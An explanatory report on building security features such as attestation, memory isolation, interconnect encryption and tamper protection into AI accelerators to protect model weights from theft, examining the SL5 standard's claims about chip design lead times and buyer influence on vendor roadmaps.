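# Getting Security Features into AI Accelerators: Design Lead Times, Limits of Retrofitting, and Buyer Influence on Chip Roadmaps

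## Why does the timing of a security request to a chip vendor matter?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, together with its attached memory. Examples include the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA and AMD sell and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). AI developers run their largest models on thousands of these chips at once, and each chip holds at least part of the model in its memory while it works. Some protections that would stop a thief from reading that memory are circuits, which engineers can add only before the design goes to the factory. A developer that wants such a protection therefore has to ask for it early, possibly years before the finished chip is in use.

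The thief wants the model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, stealing them avoids the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs to know the model's architecture and to pay for computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which makes a theft over the network easier to notice. But RAND's 38 attack methods also include break-ins, penetration of physical hardware security and tampering in the supply chain.

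### Where the weights lie unencrypted

Model weights are easy to encrypt in storage, where the disk holds scrambled data and a separate server keeps the key. But *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that a processor needs the actual values of the weights to multiply with them. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but it is not yet practical at the scale and speed that large models require. Some component along the path therefore has to decrypt the weights, and their security depends heavily on where that happens.

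The host is the server between storage and the accelerator. Its CPU and operating system control the accelerator and feed it data. In the simplest arrangement, the host decrypts the files and passes the plain weights on, so an attacker who has taken over the operating system can read them in the host's memory. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a more careful arrangement, in which only a small program called a loader decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator. The loader runs in its own virtual machine, isolated from the rest of the server. Anthropic's reason for this design was that not all accelerators fully support confidential computing, which the next part of this section explains. Techniques for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were also not well established, so for the time being Anthropic would rely on its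 computing suppliers for the physical security of the data centre and for the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart.

A stronger arrangement moves decryption into the accelerator. The host then forwards data it cannot read, and the weights are unencrypted only in the accelerator's private memory. This requires the accelerator to be able to obtain a key that the host never sees. An attacker who can probe the chip or its memory could still read the weights during computation.

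The last part of the path is the interconnect, the links that carry data between accelerators, such as NVLink or UALink. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so developers split them across many. These chips exchange intermediate results and, in some training set-ups, the weights themselves. Anyone who taps a link can read this traffic unless the chips encrypt it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these links out of their analysis and treated the accelerator as a single device attached to a host, so the path they call end-to-end covers only one chip.

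Developers have wanted better chip security for some time. Before it released GPT-5, OpenAI published a list of security measures for advanced AI, which The Decoder summarised in *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. OpenAI wanted GPUs whose identity others could verify cryptographically, and model weights that stay encrypted until they are on the GPU and that only authorised GPUs can decrypt. Verifying and authorising GPUs both require supporting mechanisms.

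### How a remote party can check a chip

Confidential computing means running work in a hardware-isolated environment, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that the machine's operator and operating system cannot read. The isolation has to come from hardware because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, software running in the operating system's core can switch off any protection that consists only of other software there.

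Isolation is of little use if the owner of the weights sends the key to the wrong machine. Attestation addresses this by providing a signed statement of a chip's identity and the firmware it is running, which the owner can check remotely. Firmware is the low-level software on the chip's own control processors, and the vendor can usually update it. The boot ROM, the first code the chip runs, sits beneath the firmware and is fixed in silicon at manufacture. Attestation depends on the root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds a secret identity key and checks that first code.

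In a typical design, the chip starts from its boot ROM, which checks the vendor's signature on the firmware before loading it. At each stage, the chip records a hash, a short fingerprint of the code it is about to run. The root of trust signs these hashes with the identity key, which never leaves the chip. A remote key server compares the signed hashes with a list of approved versions and, if they match, releases the key that decrypts the weights.

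A vendor can update the firmware on chips already running in a data centre, but it cannot replace their boot ROM or add a place to store a secret key if the designers left one out.

### Who decides what goes into a chip

Chip design begins with the architecture phase, in which engineers decide on the chip's functions and interfaces and divide up its area and power. A unit that encrypts memory traffic, for example, takes up space, draws power and sits on one of the chip's busiest paths, so it competes with other features. After the architecture phase, engineers complete and check the detailed design, then release it to the factory, a step called tape-out. They can still correct the chip after tape-out by changing some or all of the masks, the patterns from which the factory prints it, and making a new physical revision called a stepping. Because a stepping takes money and time, the period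 after tape-out is a poor time to request a new security feature.

An AI developer that wants a security feature in a chip depends on several other companies. The developer owns the model weights and knows which threats it is worried about. A cloud operator often owns the machines, so it buys the chips and controls the hosts. A merchant vendor, such as NVIDIA or AMD, designs accelerators and sells them to many customers. A foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures the designs it receives and has no say in whether a chip encrypts its memory.

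The vendor of a merchant chip decides which security features to include. Its roadmap, the plan for the features and release dates of coming chip generations, has to serve all its customers, most of whom do not expect a foreign intelligence service to try to steal their data. A developer can ask for a feature and offer to buy more chips or pay more for them, but it cannot require the vendor to add the feature.

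With a custom chip, by contrast, a developer or cloud company commissions the accelerator for its own use, usually with an implementation partner such as Broadcom, and writes the requirements itself, within the limits of what the partner can build and the foundry can make. The roles can also overlap, as at Google, which develops models, operates a cloud and designs TPUs. OpenAI deals with hardware designers both inside and outside the company, and its advertisement for a hardware security architect listed aligning internal and external partners with its trusted-computing requirements as one of the duties.

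### The SL5 standard

The most explicit advice to approach vendors early appears in a document about Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level of security an AI company could aim for. RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. SL1 is meant to hold off amateurs, and SL5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. When it announced the report, RAND (2024) acknowledged that some of the measures against such states "aren't yet feasible".

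In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out to turn the top security level into requirements. The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, which began work in March 2025 as a project within the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology. The institute's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI companies, data-centre operators and chip providers among the participants. The standard's acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. The standard also gives advice on how companies such as NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom plan, but the acknowledgements name nobody from those three, though the authors call the list unfinished.

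The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still listed version 0.1 when it was updated on 4 June 2026, and no later version had been found by October. The draft supplements NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. It is deliberately incomplete, starting with requirements that organisations must plan years ahead, such as secure buildings and hardware, and leaving most of the others for later revisions.

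Thiergart and colleagues describe an attacker comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attacker can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. They want accelerators that protect a model even when this attacker controls the host, listens in on the links between chips or gets hold of the hardware. They judge that current products fall short, partly because commercial vendors leave physical attacks out of the threats they design against.

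Their target date is 2028/2029. The main use they foresee is at a company close to automating its own AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. They do not ask companies to operate at SL5 from now on. The aim is to keep the option open, so that a lab could activate SL5 within six months of choosing to do so. (The Institute for Security and Technology gives the period as three to six months.)

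Leading developers are still far from secure against state hackers. Daily Sabah, in *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, relayed a Financial Times report that placed both companies at or just below SL3. That report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the claim. However, according to Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Anthropic itself acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections were not enough against state hackers using advanced methods, and said it believed no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

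RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls designed to be introduced within six to 12 months. Hardware for SL5 does not fit that schedule. In six months, a lab can change its procedures and perhaps install existing servers, but the chips in those servers must already have the right circuits. Activating SL5 within six months therefore depends on decisions that vendors make long before any lab chooses to activate it.

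### Three claims in one sentence

Thiergart and colleagues conclude that organisations must engage accelerator vendors during architecture phases, because hardware security features "require years to develop" and influence over roadmaps "cannot be gained retroactively". Their sentence making this argument has no citation or figure, and it combines three claims that may be true to different degrees.

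One reason given for asking early is that some protections must be in silicon. If a developer could get the same protection from firmware, the host or a locked cage around the server, it would not need to hurry to the vendor. The paper that makes this claim also describes a weakness that could be addressed without new silicon. On current accelerators, an attacker might combine several individually authorised operations to smuggle data out. A vendor could close that gap with new features, or a lab could run only fused kernels (programs for the accelerator that merge many steps into one) after verifying that they leak nothing, alone or in combination. The second option needs no help from a vendor, though according to the paper it may complicate the lab's own work. The claim therefore needs to be tested separately for each protection.

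Another claim is that silicon takes years. The draft appeared in March 2026, 21 months before the target if that means the start of 2028 and 45 months before it if that means the end of 2029. A feature that takes two years from request to use would miss the earlier date but could easily meet the later one. Any figure also depends on what period it covers. A vendor might count from the start of design to tape-out, while a lab cares about the time from its request until it has enough working chips.

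A buyer who comes too late to influence one chip may still be in time for its successor, because roadmaps cover several generations, but it will have to wait. The standard's claim that late influence is impossible is true, but not very informative, if it means only that nobody can put a new circuit into a chip that has already been made. The broader claim, that a developer who stays away during the architecture phase loses its say over what the vendor builds, is about bargaining, and physics does not settle it. The standard is also inconsistent about the deadline. Its guidance on purchasing contracts recommends communicating requirements during "architecture and design phases" and requires features to be in the design before tape-out, which allows more time than the architecture phase alone.

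These claims need different kinds of evidence. Engineering analysis can show which protections need circuits, and product histories can show how long circuits take to develop. Testing whether late requests can succeed requires records of who asked vendors for what, when they asked, and what they got. Companies seldom publish such records, so the evidence may well be strong that some protections need circuits but much weaker that late requests cannot succeed.

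## Which protections must the chip itself provide?

Thiergart and colleagues recommend that buyers of AI accelerators require six hardware features in their contracts: a root of trust with an identity provisioned in hardware, attestation, execution integrity verification, memory isolation that the accelerator controls, interconnect encryption, and tamper protection. Their guidance on SA-4, the NIST control for acquisitions, lists these features and links each to other controls that define it. The features differ greatly in how much they depend on silicon. For example, encrypting the links between chips takes dedicated circuits, but firmware can handle most of attestation once the chip has a secret key and the first program it runs is trustworthy.

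### Identity, attestation and trusted code

The manufacturer usually gives each chip its own secret identity key at the factory by burning e-fuses, tiny links in the silicon that change permanently. If this key were stored on the host instead, an attacker who had taken over the host could copy it and impersonate the chip with a program running elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues also ask for a dedicated store that the host cannot read for the accelerator's other keys.

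NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, uses such a key for attestation. The H100's firmware is closed, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) by intercepting traffic between the drivers and the GPU and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents. They concluded that only one small security processor on the GPU can read the fused key. To attest, the GPU combines this key with hashes of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign a report with 64 measurement records. The verifier follows a chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's own and checks with NVIDIA's servers that none has been revoked. It then compares the records with the values NVIDIA publishes for approved firmware. A compromised host can withhold the report but cannot forge the signature.

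Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to authenticate one another before they exchange data, without relying on the host to confirm their identities. The authentication uses the same fused key, and firmware handles the exchange.

Execution integrity verification checks the code that runs on the chip, starting with the firmware. The firmware operates most of the other protections, so an attacker who replaced it could switch them off. On the H100, the driver delivers part of the firmware through unprotected host memory, so the GPU itself has to check the firmware's signature before running it. Some boards also have a separate Microchip controller that checks the first firmware to run a second time. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that circuits on the GPU prevent any change to the firmware after it loads until the next reset.

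Thiergart and colleagues extend the requirement to operator binaries, the small programs that carry out steps such as matrix multiplication. The accelerator must do this check itself because a compromised host could approve one binary and then send another. Firmware can do the check if the chip already has a suitable processor.

### Memory isolation, links and tampering

A host normally has wide access to an accelerator's memory. It copies data in and out by direct memory access (DMA), a transfer that needs no help from the processor once it has started, and it changes the accelerator's settings through control registers. To shut the host out, the accelerator needs a circuit that checks each incoming request against a table of permitted addresses, and sole control of that table. A similar table kept by the host's operating system would not protect the accelerator, because in this threat model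 the attacker controls the operating system.

Gu and colleagues tested the H100's barrier by reading the GPU's entire 16 MB register window, four bytes at a time. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values. With it on, the share fell to 0.02%, or 1,042 fields. The barrier also keeps the host out of a protected region of the GPU's memory. NVIDIA has not documented what most of the registers do, and Gu and colleagues urged it to explain why some need to stay readable when confidential computing is on.

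Attackers can also exploit debugging tools, which engineers use to inspect memory and follow a program as it runs. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA's confidential mode disables the GPU's debugging port and performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what the chip is doing.

Interconnect encryption protects data that accelerators send directly to each other. The host does not handle this traffic and so cannot encrypt it. Routing the data through the host would slow the work and expose the data to the machine that the design is meant to exclude.

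NVIDIA protects traffic entering and leaving its GPUs with AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts a message and adds a tag that reveals any alteration. Each message uses a new counter value. The receiver keeps its own count, so if an attacker records a message and sends it again, the tag no longer matches.

General-purpose processors on the accelerator could run the same method, but too slowly for these links. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) measured the method's speed on the four general-purpose cores of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. Speed peaked at 6.1 GB per second for 1 KB blocks and settled at around 1.6 GB per second for larger ones. NVLink carries hundreds of gigabytes per second, so using a firmware update to make up for missing encryption circuits would slow the link enormously.

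Tamper protection deals with attackers who have the hardware in their hands. On the H100, the weights lie unencrypted not only in the compute cores but also in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory inside the same package as the processor. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want protection wherever unencrypted data exists, including the compute cores. They leave the choice of mechanism open, but mention erasing sensitive data when the chip detects an attack. Common mechanisms include a mesh of fine wires that breaks when someone drills through it, and sensors for abnormal voltage, temperature or light. Software on the host cannot notice a probe touching a memory stack, and the attacker may have taken the accelerator out of the server anyway. (External enclosures can supply some of this protection, as a later section explains.)

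Thiergart and colleagues also want chip companies to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, because someone who alters the chip then could add a backdoor that bypasses all the other security features.

### One request from start to finish

These features protect the weights only if the accelerator uses them in the right order. Thiergart and colleagues require it to revoke the host's access before decrypting incoming data, and to finish encrypting the results before restoring that access. They point to the research design Ascend-CC as a promising example. Dhar and colleagues, its developers at Huawei's Zurich research centre and ETH Zurich, set out to trust only the accelerator and to treat the whole host, including the CPU, as hostile.

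Before any work begins, the model's owner and the user each agree on a secret key with the accelerator. They use an authenticated Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties derive a shared key over a connection that others can read. Each request then follows these steps.

1. The host copies the encrypted model and the user's encrypted prompt into the accelerator's memory, then asks the accelerator to run the model.
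2. The accelerator's firmware deletes the entries for those parts of memory, and for the working space, from the table that governs DMA. The host can no longer read or write there.
3. The firmware checks that the queued operations are the approved ones and that they are in the right order.
4. Processor cores on the accelerator decrypt the model and the prompt in place.
5. The accelerator runs the model and keeps the output in memory that the host cannot reach.
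6. The processor cores encrypt the output with the user's key.
7. The firmware overwrites the prompt with zeros and restores the host's access to the input and output areas. The host collects the encrypted output.

The weights stay decrypted and locked between requests, so the accelerator needs to decrypt them only once per session. For each new prompt, it repeats the cycle only for the prompt and the output.

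In Ascend-CC, the firmware starts decrypting the weights only after its memory manager confirms that the accelerator's memory is locked. If decryption came first, the host could read the weights before the lock was in place, and a hostile host might try to interrupt the accelerator at that point. With Ascend-CC's order, an interruption between the two steps leaves only encrypted data to read.

The host could also try to give the address of the weights as the output location. To prevent this, the firmware records the permitted direction of transfer for each area of memory and never lets the host copy out an area that it used for input.

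The check in step 3 addresses the attack described in the previous section, in which the host combines several authorised operations to smuggle data out. It uses message authentication codes (MACs), short codes that only someone with the right key can compute. Suppose the model uses three operator binaries, B1, B2 and B3. The model's owner computes a code for the whole sequence and gives it to the user:

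T = MAC(owner's key; B1, B2, B3)

The host decides where in memory the binaries will go and sends the list of starting addresses, A, to the user. The user replies with two codes:

P1 = MAC(user's key; A)

P2 = MAC(user's key; T)

Once the memory is locked, the accelerator recomputes P1 from the addresses actually in its queue. It then decrypts the binaries at those addresses, checks each one, and recomputes T and P2. An extra copying operation would change the list of addresses, and a substituted binary would change T. Either change would cause a mismatch in the codes, so the accelerator would stop before decrypting the weights.

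In tests by Dhar and colleagues, the protection added little to the running time, at least for longer inputs. With GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, it added 16.03% for inputs of 50 tokens but 0.91% for inputs of about 2,000. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, it added 0.028% at the longer length. The overhead falls because larger models and longer inputs increase the amount of computation far more than the amount of data to encrypt.

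Loading the model is slower because the accelerator has to decrypt all of it. For GPT-Neo, this added 50% to 71% to a loading time of about a quarter of a second. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 16 GB, so decrypting it at the peak speed of 6.1 GB per second would take about 2.6 seconds. This delay matters little for a server that keeps the same model loaded for hours.

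The tests ran on one accelerator at a time, with one request per batch and models of at most 13 billion parameters. The figures therefore leave out the overhead of encrypting traffic between chips, which the largest models would need. Dhar and colleagues also argue that a cloud provider with physical access could not compromise the device, because all data is encrypted on its way in and out. This encryption protects against a tap on the connection to the host, but not against a probe inside the package, where the decrypted weights sit in HBM. The design does not try to defend against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use.

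Ascend-CC needed no change to the chip's circuits, but it relied on several that the 910A already had: a fused identity key, a protected store for other keys, a DMA table that the chip's own control processor could manage, and processor cores with encryption instructions. Without those circuits, the developers could not have done the same work in firmware. As Dhar and colleagues note, an earlier design for a Graphcore accelerator also excluded the host, but required extensive hardware changes. Even on the 910A, a buyer could not install Ascend-CC alone, because the chip accepts only firmware that Huawei has signed.

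### Native support or a bridge from the CPU

Ascend-CC is an example of what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call native support, in which the accelerator itself provides isolation, encryption and attestation. In the strictest form of native support, only the accelerator can obtain the decryption key. In a weaker form, a program in a second protected environment on the CPU decrypts the data, encrypts it again for the accelerator and sends it on. This is easier to fit into existing software, but the owner of the weights must trust the CPU's protection as well as the accelerator's.

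The alternative, for accelerators that lack native support or do not use it, is a bridge that extends a protected environment on the CPU to the accelerator. One way is to let only the processor cores assigned to the protected environment communicate with the accelerator. Another is to treat an entire virtual machine as the protected environment, although this means trusting its operating system and all the services running on it. The loader that Anthropic described in 2025 resembles this arrangement.

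Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the bridge as "not airtight", because data travels unencrypted from the CPU to the accelerator. The accelerator must also still isolate its memory and disable its debugging tools. For a developer whose accelerators are already installed, a bridge can make theft harder for an attacker who has broken into the host over the network, but it offers little protection against someone who can attach a recording device to the server.

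Thiergart and colleagues' definition of SL5 calls for the strictest form of native support, in which data arrives encrypted from its source and is decrypted only inside the accelerator. This rules out both the bridge and a second protected environment on the CPU.

### What current accelerators provide

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues used NVIDIA's Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, as their example of the gap. They wrote that its memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected environment on the CPU. NVIDIA's documents largely support this. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur stated that confidential computing on both Hopper and Blackwell requires a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, which protect virtual machines from the host.

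Gu and colleagues found that on the H100, that virtual machine holds the sensitive code and data before passing them to the GPU, shares the encryption keys, and has full power to configure the GPU. An attacker who breaks into it can therefore undermine the GPU's protection without attacking the GPU itself. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, the driver, which runs on the CPU side, also sets the flag that tracks whether the system has passed attestation.

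But the standard's description is too simple. The H100 GPU itself contains the circuits that keep the host out of protected memory, and it checks the signatures on its own firmware. The CPU holds the keys, configures the GPU and supplies the programs it runs. So some of the circuits needed for independent protection already exist. NVIDIA's white paper does not show whether the company could remove the CPU's role with new firmware alone, as Huawei's researchers did, or would need to change the chip.

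The claim that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks is also only partly true. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA designs against "basic physical attacks", such as inserting a device into a connection to record its traffic, but not against "sophisticated physical attacks". Gu and colleagues place opening the package to probe the HBM in the second group, and note that this would probably destroy the chip. That risk might deter a thief with one stolen GPU, but an attacker with a budget of $1 billion could afford to ruin many chips while learning how to do it. Commercial threat models therefore still leave a gap for SL5, but it is narrower than the standard suggests.

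Nertney and Mandakolathur report that Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves traffic over NVLink, the link between GPUs, unencrypted, while that of its successor, Blackwell, encrypts it for up to eight GPUs. But NVIDIA's release notes for its trusted-computing software, published the same month, listed only single-GPU modes for Blackwell (NVIDIA, 2025). A chip may therefore contain the circuits for a feature before customers can use it.

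Working circuits do not guarantee a secure system either. Gu and colleagues found that in some control messages between the CPU and the H100, the commands were encrypted but the information around them was not. An attacker on the host could therefore follow what the system was doing and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting that information too.

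NVIDIA's undated product page *Confidential AI Solutions* claims that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a full-rack system from the generation after Blackwell, runs almost as fast with encryption as without it. NVIDIA has also reported minimal overhead on Blackwell in its own tests with the language model Qwen 3.5. Speed matters because buyers might switch off a protection that slows their work. But neither claim addresses whether the accelerator still has to trust the CPU, or how well it would resist a physical attack.

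The evidence against other vendors' accelerators is weaker. Thiergart and colleagues support their statement about commercial accelerators with two NVIDIA documents, and name no product from AMD, Google or Amazon. AMD's SEV and Amazon's Nitro System isolate work on the CPU and in the host's memory, so neither establishes that AMD's GPUs or Amazon's Trainium accelerators have the six features. Google designs its TPUs for its own use and could set their requirements itself. A buyer would need to ask each vendor about each of the six features. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether accelerators that meet their requirements will be available in time.

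### Which layer each feature needs

The table below shows where each feature has to be built, judging by the designs described above. Fixed logic means the chip's permanent circuits. The package is the housing that holds the processor and its HBM, and the board is the circuit board it sits on. A buyer has to ask for any feature in the first two columns before tape-out.

| Feature | Fixed logic | Boot ROM and fuses | Firmware | Package | Board |
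|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Key store that the host cannot read | Unique identity key and first code | Derives keys for each session | Helps to protect the key from probing | Optional second controller |
| Attestation | Restricts access to the signing key | Identity key and first measurement | Collects measurements and produces the report | Not needed | Not needed |
| Execution integrity verification | Prevents changes to firmware after loading | First signature check | Checks later firmware, operator binaries and their order | Not needed | Optional second check of early firmware |
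| Memory isolation | Checks every request from the host | Trusted start for the firmware in control | Locks and unlocks memory in the right order | Not needed | Not needed |
| Interconnect encryption | Encryption engines that keep up with the links | Identity key for authenticating other chips | Agrees on keys and replaces them | Not needed | Switches must be able to carry encrypted traffic |
| Tamper protection | Sensors and circuits that erase keys | Not enough by themselves | Decides how to respond to an alarm | Mesh or other barrier around the processor and HBM | Further sensors, and power for them when the server is off |

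## How long does a security requirement take to reach working chips?

How early a buyer has to request the circuits in that table depends on which stages of chip development are counted, and published figures seldom cover the same ones. OpenAI says its first accelerator, Jalapeño, took nine months. Measured from hiring the first engineers to delivering most of the chips, the same project should take about three and a half years.

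### From a requirement to a finished design

A chip begins with a product definition, in which the vendor decides what work the chip will do, who will buy it and which attackers it has to withstand. Adding a security requirement at this stage takes little work because only a document has to change. The later the requirement is added, the more finished work the engineers have to redo.

Suppose a buyer wants the chip to encrypt its links to other accelerators. In the architecture phase, engineers have to find space and power for the encryption circuits, decide where the chip will keep the keys, and make sure the switches can carry encrypted traffic. On a chip like Jalapeño, the circuits would have to be very fast. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report that each chip can send 600 GB per second to others in its rack and another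 200 GB per second to other racks. Encrypting all that traffic would take about 130 times the peak speed that Dhar and colleagues measured on the Ascend's general-purpose cores.

Space on the chip is also limited. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* estimates from photographs that the main die, the piece of silicon with the compute cores, measures about 840 square millimetres. The factory's machines can print a die of at most 858 square millimetres, so any new circuit on the main die would have to displace something else. Jalapeño has a separate, smaller die for its external links, and the encryption might fit there, but only if the architects plan for it.

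In logic design, engineers describe the circuits in a hardware description language. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a security gap at this level in one module of the NVDLA, an open-source accelerator that NVIDIA published. The module receives requests to change the chip's settings and passes them on to the right component. Each request is 50 bits long and has fields for an address and for data, but none for the sender's privileges, so the module cannot tell an authorised sender from an unauthorised one. One remedy the paper suggests is to add that information to the request, but engineers would then have to change every circuit that creates or reads such a request.

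Verification checks that the design does what it should. Engineers simulate the circuits and use formal methods, which prove mathematically that certain errors cannot occur. When Hasan and colleagues simulated 31 requests that carried no proof of privilege, the module forwarded 30 of them to working parts of the chip, and the other went to an unused address. Hasan and colleagues do not claim that real products with this module are open to attack, because the rest of the chip may filter the requests first.

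Engineers have to test a new security feature and repeat many of the old tests. A memory lock that works in normal use might open when the chip resets or enters a power-saving state. Reopening this stage, called verification, is therefore time-consuming. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 engineers and managers by a maker of chip-design software, found that verification takes roughly half of a project's time and that most projects run late.

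In the next stage, physical layout, engineers place the circuits on the die and wire them together. Adding an encryption unit at this point lengthens the wires around it and slows their signals. The team then has to move other circuits and recheck timing, power and heat.

Designing a custom chip from scratch usually takes 18 months to two years, according to Tom's Hardware. Chip companies publish little about how long each stage takes, so outsiders can't say with confidence how much of that time passes before the architecture is fixed.

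### From the factory to volume

The factory builds the chip layer by layer, and other machines then package it with its memory. This seems to have taken about six months for Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues date the tape-out to November 2025 and write that nine months later OpenAI had spent three months on bring-up, when engineers power up the first chips and get software running on them. A vendor that has never put identity keys into its chips must also set up a secure way to create and record them during manufacturing.

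During bring-up, engineers learn whether the protections work in physical chips. Fixing an error in the boot ROM or in the circuits that guard the keys may require a new stepping.

Few chips go into production without a respin. Harry Foster of Siemens EDA said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that about 30% of projects had historically succeeded with their first silicon, before the share fell to 24% and then to 14% in the 2024 survey. By Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), it had fallen to 5%. The survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so only the last two figures are properly comparable, but the drop between them is still large. In Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster says the decline is especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design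 their own, including the largest cloud companies.

These figures are self-reported and cover many kinds of chip. Respondents named security and firmware among the contributors to new steppings, but Foster warns that the study does not establish what caused the decline. Experienced designers may also do much better than average. On Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, chief executive Hock Tan claimed that the company had consistently taken Google's TPUs from definition to production without remaking the silicon. However, Tan was promoting Broadcom's services, and the TPU is a mature line. A developer making its first chip with a new security feature should allow for at least one extra stepping.

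Designers can evidently do more with a stepping, or chip revision, than repair faults. OpenAI measured its published results for Jalapeño on the A0 stepping, and by August 2026 the next one, B0, was already in the factory. Shan and colleagues report that B0 improves performance per watt by roughly 25% and offers much better tracing, which lets engineers follow what the chip does as it runs. Designers could probably also use a stepping to correct a faulty memory lock or add a check to the boot process. Adding a full-speed encryption unit, however, would require them to revisit how the chip's space and power are divided and rework much of the layout.

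Attackers could also exploit better tracing, so a stepping that extends it needs another check that the chip disables tracing when handling secret weights.

Before the last stage, volume production, working chips must go through production qualification, the tests that show whether they can be made and run reliably in large numbers. OpenAI was still doing these tests in August 2026. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI would collect reliability data with data-centre partners through January. They expected production to rise gradually over 2027, with most of the output at the end of the year.

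### The different clocks for Jalapeño

When OpenAI (2026) unveiled the chip in June 2026, it claimed that the project had taken nine months "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out" and suggested that this was the fastest ever for an advanced high-performance chip. The announcement's summary shortened this to "from design to production in nine months", which is a much stronger claim. OpenAI had only engineering samples seven months after tape-out.

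SemiAnalysis (Shan and colleagues) counts from an earlier point. It reports that OpenAI began hiring the team in the middle of 2024 and taped out about 16 months later. It also gives a figure of nine months, but that runs from tape-out to the first benchmark results. The account is not fully independent, because OpenAI invited SemiAnalysis to its labs and supplied the performance numbers.

The two counts to tape-out are compatible if "initial design" means about February 2025, nine months before November. OpenAI has not published a starting date, so this is an inference, but OpenAI supports it in a later post on chip design, where it says it started using its o3-mini model to help design Jalapeño in early 2025. If the inference is right, OpenAI's count starts about seven months after the first hiring.

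OpenAI has not described what the team did in those months. Hiring surely took some of the time, but the team probably also defined the product and made early architecture decisions. If so, the nine months leave out much of the period when a buyer could most easily have asked for a security feature.

The project also had advantages that a new security feature might not share. Tom's Hardware points out that Broadcom reuses much of its logic across its customers' chips. Richard Ho, who leads hardware at OpenAI, said in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* that the team chose an established host CPU because it wanted to avoid unnecessary risks and design quickly. An untested protection against physical attack is the kind of risk such a team would avoid. OpenAI's announcements of Jalapeño discuss speed, power and cost at length but mention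 no security features. The chip may have some, but its nine months do not show how long it would take to build the features that Thiergart and colleagues want.

Whether Jalapeño has reached its first deployment is unclear. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the planned start. OpenAI told Axios to expect only a limited number of systems that year (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*). Broadcom said in September that it had shipped Jalapeño during the previous quarter, but those shipments may have been samples or early test systems. Tom's Hardware described the chip as "being deployed internally", but on 3 November the Russian-language report *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC* (2026) still described the first deployments as planned.

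The latest news is from 1 December, when CNA's *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* relayed a report that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips in a data centre whose owner was still arranging loans. Reuters could not verify the report. There was still no public confirmation that the chips had begun regular work, so the figures below use the planned deployment date. If deployment slips into 2027, the times to first deployment will increase by the length of the delay.

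### Yearly releases from designs that take years

AMD and other vendors release new accelerators every year (Ellis, 2025, *Industry Hardware Panel*, slides on AMD's plans). They can do this because they work on several chips at once. A company that needs three years for each chip and releases one every year has about three in progress at any time. One may be in the factory while engineers verify another and architects define a third.

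A vendor that releases a chip every year may still need more than a year to turn a request into silicon, because the chip due next year may already have taped out. A large new circuit has to go into the design at the earliest stage, although a smaller change, such as an extra check in the boot ROM, might still fit into the design ahead of it. Ellis also mentions a "tick-tock" release model, which in the chip industry generally means alternating between larger and smaller changes. If a vendor follows that pattern strictly, a buyer who misses a major redesign could wait two years for the next.

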